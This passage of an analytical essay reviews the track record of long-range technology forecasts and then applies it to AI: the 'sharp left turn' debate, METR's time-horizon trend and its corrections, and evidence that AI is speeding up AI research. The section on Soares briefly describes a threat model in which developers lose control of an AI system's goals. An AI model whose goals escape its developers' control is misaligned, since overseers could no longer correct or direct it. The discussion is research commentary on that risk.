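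Experts did better on the looser test of whether a predicted event happened at all, where their forecasts had the highest success rate. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The looser test is somewhat easy to pass, since a prediction with no deadline can only become more likely to come true as time passes. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest. The reason can't be determined from the data, though Albright's steady trends are an obvious candidate.

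Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, but her team could determine the outcomes of only 435, so the results describe the forecasts that were easiest to check.

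A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date. For example, a 1980 document predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The horizon was 20 years, so the date could be off by up to six years. The population reached that figure two or three years late, so the forecast was a hit.

About 35% of the forecasts were hits. Leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, the rates were:

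| Method | Forecasts | Hits | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 1 |

Extrapolating from data came first, and its lead over scenarios and experts was statistically significant. Its lead over models and qualitative trends was not.

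It's risky to read much into the ranking, because each method appears in so few documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. The three documents that used quantitative trends had hit rates of 68% (NASA on spaceflight), 42% (the United Nations on urban and rural population) and 20% (the UN's food agency on farming). That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods. Predicting the date of a scientific breakthrough is also harder than predicting how many people will live in cities, whatever the method.

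Mullins's figures don't support her conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. After she removed outliers, the experts were right 17% of the time. She tested for methods that did significantly worse than guessing, and the experts' shortfall was small enough to be chance, but that isn't evidence that they did better than guessing.

The 12 outliers, all failures, missed by more than 23 years. One, from 1964, said that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although American troops had been using the bazooka since 1942. In such cases, the researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast. Only 22% of the forecasts needed no interpretation, and 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. To check a prediction about the share of energy used by cars, for instance, the researchers had to count buses and trucks as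 cars.

Accuracy also varied by subject. Forecasts about population were right 41% of the time, and forecasts about the economy only 18%. More than half the economic forecasts came from scenarios, which may partly explain the low figure, but the result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to forecast economic growth decades ahead.

Neither study found that forecasters tend to expect change too early or too late. This supports extrapolation less than it seems to, because one can only measure how early or late an event was if it happened. In Mullins's sample, 187 of 423 forecasts had no date for the event. Many of these were presumably for things that still hadn't happened, and counting them would make the forecasters look too optimistic about the pace of change. The RAND experts erred the other way on events that did happen, which occurred on average about six years sooner than they had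 expected.

### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Kurzweil is a natural test case because he openly extends exponential trends and has published many predictions with dates, but his record is disputed. The usual claim, which appears in an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, is that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a success rate of 86%. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a number of futurists in a 2022 essay, quoted that claim, went through the list of predictions the article cited, and put the rate at 7%.

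A third set of results lies in between. The researcher Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who reviewed extrapolation methods) had volunteers grade predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Karnofsky summarises the grades in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The volunteers judged about as many of the predictions for 2009 to be true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, they judged 52% to be simply false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

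Leniency about dates explains little of the gap, because the claimed figure would still be 78% without the 12 near misses. The standard for calling a prediction true probably matters more. Luu grades predictions as written and objects to counting "weakly true" as true. He scores nine predictions that another programmer, Steve Yegge, made in 2004 at 4.5 as written, but at seven or eight if getting the general direction right is enough. Lenient grading therefore raises Yegge's score from 50% to between 78% and 89%. That difference is still too small to account for the gap between 7% and 86%, and the graders also used different sets of predictions.

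The volunteers' results seem the most useful of the three, because the volunteers had less at stake than Kurzweil and assessed many predictions that he made at one time for two fixed dates. The results suggest that about half of his ten-year predictions and about a quarter of his twenty-year predictions were right, excluding those the volunteers could not decide.

### What machines can do and what people do with them

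Kurzweil made some predictions about computers themselves and others about how computers would change people's lives. The two kinds went wrong for different reasons.

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. Graphics cards costing much less than that reached this speed in 2008, so he was right if a graphics card counts as a computer. For 2019, he predicted 20,000 trillion calculations per second for $4,000. This would have required the computing speed that a dollar buys to rise 5,000-fold in ten years, doubling about every ten months. The fastest graphics cards for home computers in 2019 performed somewhat more than ten trillion ordinary calculations per second and cost about $1,000. Four of them together fell short of his figure by a factor of more than 100.

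Luu thinks Kurzweil could have avoided this mistake by asking an engineer. People in the industry already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop speeding up chips at the old rate, and undergraduates were learning this. Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve without considering what produced it. Luu also says Kurzweil made the curve bend upwards by including one very old data point from before silicon chips.

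Sometimes he started from the wrong rate. In 2001, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual gain at 0.2 years per year in America and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Because his starting rate was already too high, extrapolation was only part of the problem.

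Predictions about everyday life also require predicting how people and companies will use a technology. In 2005, Kurzweil expected that by the end of the decade computers would disappear into glasses and clothing, and that going to a website would mean entering a virtual world. Luu points out that this assumes companies will use better technology to improve their service, when they might prefer to provide the same service more cheaply. Another futurist, Patrick Dixon, saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but most households had no use for more lines, even if they could afford them.

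*Futurism's Track Record* describes the same pattern, based on wide but unsystematic reading. Past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become technically possible, though they often expected it too soon. They showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences.

Figures that Karnofsky published make it possible to check this. He asked the research group Arb to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reports the first group and the total, and subtracting one from the other gives the second group. All the predictions look at least 30 years ahead, and the table leaves out ambiguous cases:

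| Writer | Correct on capabilities | Correct on economy and culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 | 12 of 37 |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 | 44 of 110 |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 | 5 of 26 |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

Clarke, Heinlein and Asimov all did better on predictions about capabilities. The difference is fairly large, though most of the predictions are Clarke's and there are few from Heinlein and Asimov. Kurzweil's and Dixon's predictions show a difference in the same direction.

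### Fine, bad or impossible to tell

Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, called the overall record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "fine". He wanted to know whether the failures of past futurists were a good reason to dismiss forecasts about AI and the long-run future. He picked these three because they were famous for their stories and not for their predictions, so that he couldn't be accused of selecting people who happened to be right. Asimov and Clarke made what he considered quite detailed and unobvious predictions, and got nearly half of them right. Heinlein got about a third right and did very badly on the difficult ones.

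Luu thinks the record is bad. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, but most were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that had come due. Apart from Kurzweil, he could give percentages only to the physicist Michio Kaku (3%) and Dixon (10%). He found that futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything, knew little about the subjects they discussed and rarely examined their own mistakes. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), often extrapolated trends that were about to stop, such as the increase in travel speed from trains to jets to spacecraft.

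Luu found better predictions among people who knew one industry well, such as the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s. It is plausible that such knowledge helps, but his evidence is weak. He admits that he chose these people because he remembered them being right, and plenty of executives with the same knowledge were wrong. He gives the example of Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

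Part of the disagreement is about grading. Karnofsky's percentages leave out 69 predictions that Arb found ambiguous. Counting them as misses would lower the three writers' combined rate from 44% to 37%. That is still far above Luu's figures for futurists, but Luu assessed different people and different predictions, and might have graded the three writers more harshly than Arb did.

Luu and Karnofsky also want different things from a forecast. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a person who is wrong nine times out of ten. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of being right, and a one in two chance would be plenty for that. He agrees that many past forecasters were overconfident, but he sees Kahn and Wiener's 45% as a respectable number of hits, while Muehlhauser sees it as a failure of calibration. Both can be right, because people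 who want to prepare for an upheaval may reasonably act on a forecast that has an even chance of being wrong, whereas an investor who has to bet everything on it should not.

Whether 45% is impressive depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand. Kahn and Wiener did very well if an informed person in 1967 would have given each innovation a 10% chance, but worse than she would have expected if she would have given each one 60%. Nobody asked such a person at the time. Arb tried to make up for this by rating the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "speculative but on trend" and 4 or 5 meant that it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed. Predictions rated 4 or 5 came true 40% of the time, compared with 45% for the rest. Perhaps staying close to the trend did little to help the three writers, or perhaps people who already know how things turned out are poor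 judges of what used to be hard to predict.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that these records can teach us little, partly because they lack a baseline. He found the random-guess baselines of Fye and Mullins unconvincing. Few forecasters had stated how confident they were, and few had reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. Many forecasts were also too vague. One from 1964 said that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

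The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions with fixed answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. Their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, although Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had expected. But when Tetlock published his results in 2005, hardly any of his ten-year questions had come due. His questions were also about things like elections and borders. Luu suggests that predicting whether a trend will continue is easier, and gives the example of someone in 1980 predicting that computers would keep getting smaller and faster.

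Muehlhauser's argument is strong against any overall verdict, whether "fine" or "bad", but weaker against comparisons within one set of forecasts. If the same panel graded computing and medicine, its leniency affected both fields, and the difference between 80% and less than half still needs explaining. The forecasts in one field may have been easier, but a steady trend can itself make a forecast easy.

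### How far ahead past pace has helped

Mullins's results seem to show that distance makes no difference, since hit rates were about the same at every horizon. But her rule allows a larger error on a more distant forecast. A forecast for ten years ahead has to be right to within three years, and one for thirty years ahead to within nine. Her own model of a random guess, in which an event is equally likely in any of 59 years, shows how much easier this makes the distant forecasts:

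| Horizon | Hits | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 33% | 17% (at 15 years) |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 32% (at 30 years) |

On this comparison, forecasters did nearly three times as well as chance at ten years and hardly better than chance at thirty. Muehlhauser doubts the exact percentages, but the allowed error certainly grows with the horizon, so an equal hit rate at a longer horizon means less precise forecasts. This agrees with Fye and colleagues' findings, with the drop in Kurzweil's accuracy between ten and twenty years, and with the hindcasts of technology costs, where errors grew faster than the horizon.

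Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts, which seem exceptional for succeeding at 33 years, depended much less on the exact rate of change than Kurzweil's figure for 2019, which also required the rate to speed up. If the cost of computing halves every three years, it falls about 2,000-fold in 33 years. If it halves every two years, it falls more than 90,000-fold. The two results differ by a factor of 45, but either would make computers cheap enough to put one in every office, so Kahn and Wiener needed to know only that costs would keep falling for a long time.

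Past rates of change have therefore been most useful for forecasting measured quantities that had been changing steadily, such as population and the cost of computing. They seem to become less useful for predicting numbers and dates after ten or twenty years. A trend can show the direction of change for thirty years or more if it lasts, as it did in computing but not in aircraft speed. Past rates have been a much poorer guide to the growth of whole economies and to how people would use new technology.

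## The two arguments in forecasts of AI

Some people forecast AI by extrapolating a measured trend in what AI models can do. Others argue that AI could depart from its past trends, as humans departed from the rest of animal life when they developed culture. The argument from culture has led to a long and detailed public dispute, and several of the trend forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

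### Whether AI could jump as humans did

In *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI system will at some point start to perform well far outside its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering. It would not need special practice for each task, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He also expects developers to lose control of the system's goals at that point, which is separate from his claim about speed.

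As evidence, Soares cites the only case we have, in which natural selection produced humans, who then surpassed other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He mentions the objection that humans owe this to culture, and that an AI system built inside an existing culture might gain no similar advantage, but he does not try to answer it.

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope worked out an objection of this kind in detail. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Its offspring start again with genes that selection has changed only slightly. Pope thinks humans made their jump when they began to pass on enough of their learning for it to accumulate across generations.

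Pope estimated how much learning had been going to waste. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of that learning enters the shared stock of culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. This assumes that an adjustment in one brain is worth as much as a generation of selection. Perreault found a factor of only 300 for the spread of humans over the Earth, so Pope's figure is better read as the amount of learning people could have saved than as the amount they did save.

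Pope argues that AI training has no such waste to eliminate. Every step of training changes the model that people will later use. Developers often start a new model from scratch, which is a little like an animal's death, but training each leading model takes much more computation than training the one before. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% as much as the newest. Carrying over everything they had learned would therefore save little computation.

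He did not rule out rapid progress, since AI systems could create a feedback loop by doing AI research or by collecting their own new training data. But he expected these loops to produce smaller jumps than culture did for humans, and he thought forecasters should study them directly instead of citing evolution.

### Whether anyone knows why humans jumped

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that animals had never relied on genes alone to pass things on. They teach their young or let them imitate, they pass on useful microbes, and some, like beavers, leave behind an altered environment. Since so many of these channels evolved, Kulveit doubts that any species would have gained hugely by passing on somewhat more of its learning, and he suspects that something else changed.

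Language is one possibility, which Kulveit compares to a modem. Telephone wires could carry much more information than voice calls used, so adding a modem at each end let people send far more over the same wires. If language did the same for imitation, humans gained a better way to encode information rather than a bigger channel. The amount of waste in AI training would then be the wrong thing to examine, because AI systems might also find a better way to use the channels they already have.

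Pope answered that other animals already pass on about as much as their ways of transmitting knowledge allow. A chimpanzee can give her young a head start, but they can't add much to it before they pass it on, so each generation ends up about where the last one did. Kulveit thinks animals could transmit more but don't because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. He points out that animals of many species learn from each other but only humans went on to accumulate knowledge rapidly, which suggests a threshold that nobody has explained.

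The archaeological record gives each argument some support. Hand axes stayed much the same for a long time, which looks like Pope's fixed head start. But people seem to have been capable of cumulative culture long before change sped up sharply, so that ability can't have been enough by itself to cause the speedup.

Pope accepts that other conditions mattered. He claims only that a large store of wasted learning was necessary for the human jump, and that AI has no such store. If he is right, AI will not jump in the way humans did. It could still jump in another way, and Kulveit complains that the more general Pope's account becomes, the less it implies about AI.

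### How much one example can count

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to the idea that the human case is no evidence. If civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, he argues, we would surely think a sudden jump in AI less likely. The jump that did happen in the human case should therefore make us think one in AI more likely.

Pope replied that this depends on how likely the human jump was in the first place. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that learning systems have a general tendency to jump, and that such a tendency would have made the human jump certain. By Bayes' rule, which gives the right change in a belief after new evidence, her belief after learning about humans should be:

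| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | New belief in the tendency |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

Pope's view is close to the first row. He thinks the waste peculiar to evolution made a jump almost inevitable, and that Mowshowitz's slow civilisation is nearly impossible. Pope's reading of Soares is closer to the last row. If Kulveit is right that nobody understands the cause, a figure near either end is hard to defend. The human case would then raise the chance of a jump somewhat, but how much would depend mostly on guesses.

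Mowshowitz also thinks that AI systems doing AI research would closely resemble humans teaching one another. A system as good as a human researcher, running faster and in many copies, could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Pope sees less of a resemblance, but he had listed the same feedback loop. They therefore agree that it is worth watching how much AI contributes to its own development.

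Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks Pope left out part of the process. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he says that scientific progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Pope dealt mainly with transmission, where AI systems already resemble humans. Byrnes thinks the larger change will come when AI systems can also select good ideas and build on them without human help.

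Results are easy to judge in some fields. The program AlphaZero could improve at chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won, and software can check a formal proof. Moral philosophy and military strategy have no such test. Yet mathematicians made progress for centuries without proof-checking software because they could often tell whether an idea made sense, and they got better at judging this. Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree, though he warned that this could change quickly.

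### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve to each model's results:

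chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI models usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which a model completes more reliably than others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

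Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. They added that growth might have sped up since 2024.

### From one hour to twelve in a year

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR later put its time horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. One doubling every 207 days would give 1.67 doublings in that time, and 60 × 2^1.67 is 191 minutes. METR measured nearly four times as much:

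| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days (the 2025 paper) | 3.2 hours |
| Four months | 7 hours |
| 89 days (fitted afterwards) | 15 hours |
| Measured | about 12 hours |

The measured rise corresponds to a doubling about every 97 days. The forecast underestimated progress, which is unusual, since long-range trend forecasts of technology costs tended to overestimate it slightly. Damping the trend, which helped in the M4 competition, would have made this forecast less accurate.

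The 89-day rate comes from an update that METR (2026) published in January. It covers growth since 2024, so METR fitted it to data from most of the year in the example, and its closeness to the result is not evidence that it forecasts well. METR had also increased the number of tasks in the test from 170 to 228 and revised or removed dozens of existing ones. These changes lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days on the old tasks, and it fell by about a fifth mainly because METR changed the tasks.

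A fairer test of the January rates starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 73 days before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January table. Doubling every 89 days gives 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, and doubling every 196 days, METR's updated rate for the whole period since 2019, gives 6.9 hours. Both predictions are too low, but one model after ten weeks is a very small test. The trend also did not keep getting steeper. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days in January, and it is about 129 days in a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that runs to April 2026.

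### How solid the twelve hours are

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. The old calculation penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve too flat. When a model passes most of the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its curve should fall, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The example above combines a 2025 value from before the correction with a 2026 value from after it, so it probably understates the growth a little.

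In a note by METR (2026) on the correction, other reasonable choices also changed the result for Opus 4.6:

- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowered it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.
- Fitting a different kind of curve lowered recent horizons by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in the estimated length of tasks might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to 60%.

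Applying any one of these still leaves the horizon at least about twice the 3.2-hour forecast. Applying all three at the sizes given would bring it down to about 3.3 hours, but they probably overlap, and some would also lower the starting value. So the old rate was very likely too slow, though by how much is uncertain.

Errors in the estimates of how long people take on tasks seem to affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in these estimates and found that no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, while one kind of systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it, for instance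 if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, so some of the fast growth since then came from passing through this easier range. That doesn't explain the rise from one hour to twelve, which is entirely above the range.

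### Why METR stopped trusting values above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR estimated the times for 26 of those 31 because it had no measurement of a person completing them. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too long, because estimates can err in either direction and the tasks with overestimated times tend to end up at the top of the range.

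With so few hard tasks, better results on easy ones can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to be fairly flat to allow for some failures on easy tasks. Without those failures, it could fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

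On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecaster who compares later values of 20 and 40 hours may be comparing guesses about tasks that were not in the test.

METR published a revised test on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include some that are much longer and more open-ended, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

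The results were weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Byrnes's point about judgement. Developers can train a model by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answer, but they can't easily train it this way to choose a new research direction.

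Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that they are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. Most real software jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular project, while METR's tasks come with complete instructions. A 12-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a capable newcomer could do in 12 hours than to what an experienced employee could.

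### Forecasts that missed in both directions

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates steeply during 2027. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that the quantities they could measure had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months.

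Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

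These results are consistent, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected growth to accelerate, many of the experts expected less growth than the trend implied, and the actual outcome fell between the two. The comparison weakens the idea that forecasters as a group expect too much because of recent progress. We can't conclude much from it about longer forecasts, because all of these cover a few years at most.

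Whether a forecast looks too fast also depends on what people measure. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend and *AI 2027* both greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. By his account, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied. The data cover only four months, and he had no comparable data from Anthropic. Still, his figures come from the kind of work that would have to speed up for AI to accelerate its own development.

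### Whether AI is changing AI research

All these trend forecasts assume that the process behind the trend stays the same or changes in a known way. If AI systems do a large share of AI research, that could be a structural break. The argument from genetic to cultural evolution has implications for this century only if there is a second change of process, and this would be that change.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervised the work. A rise in the share of work led by Claude does not necessarily mean faster progress, and the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace.

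METR reached a stronger conclusion, published on 5 November, after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, the company had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

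METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. If the figure is right, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

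In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that METR's own team had not expected the result to show substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz puts the finding several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although the *AI 2027* team had found that progress in 2025 was behind that schedule.

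There are good reasons to be cautious about the speed-up. METR's wider range for it, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the earlier comparison period may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

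The estimate also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Including the company's unreleased models, which outsiders are least able to test, makes that conclusion much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

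In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and even if they were accurate, they would not imply that the company progresses 12 times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, all of the work takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

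Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI research without human involvement less than a year away. But a year of faster progress could be followed by very different amounts of progress. Suppose the pace has doubled. If further discoveries become harder to make and the pace falls back, the next three years will bring three years of progress at the old rate. If the pace stays doubled, they will bring six. If better AI makes research faster again and the pace doubles every year, they will bring 28 (4 + 8 + 16). METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had little confidence in that conclusion.
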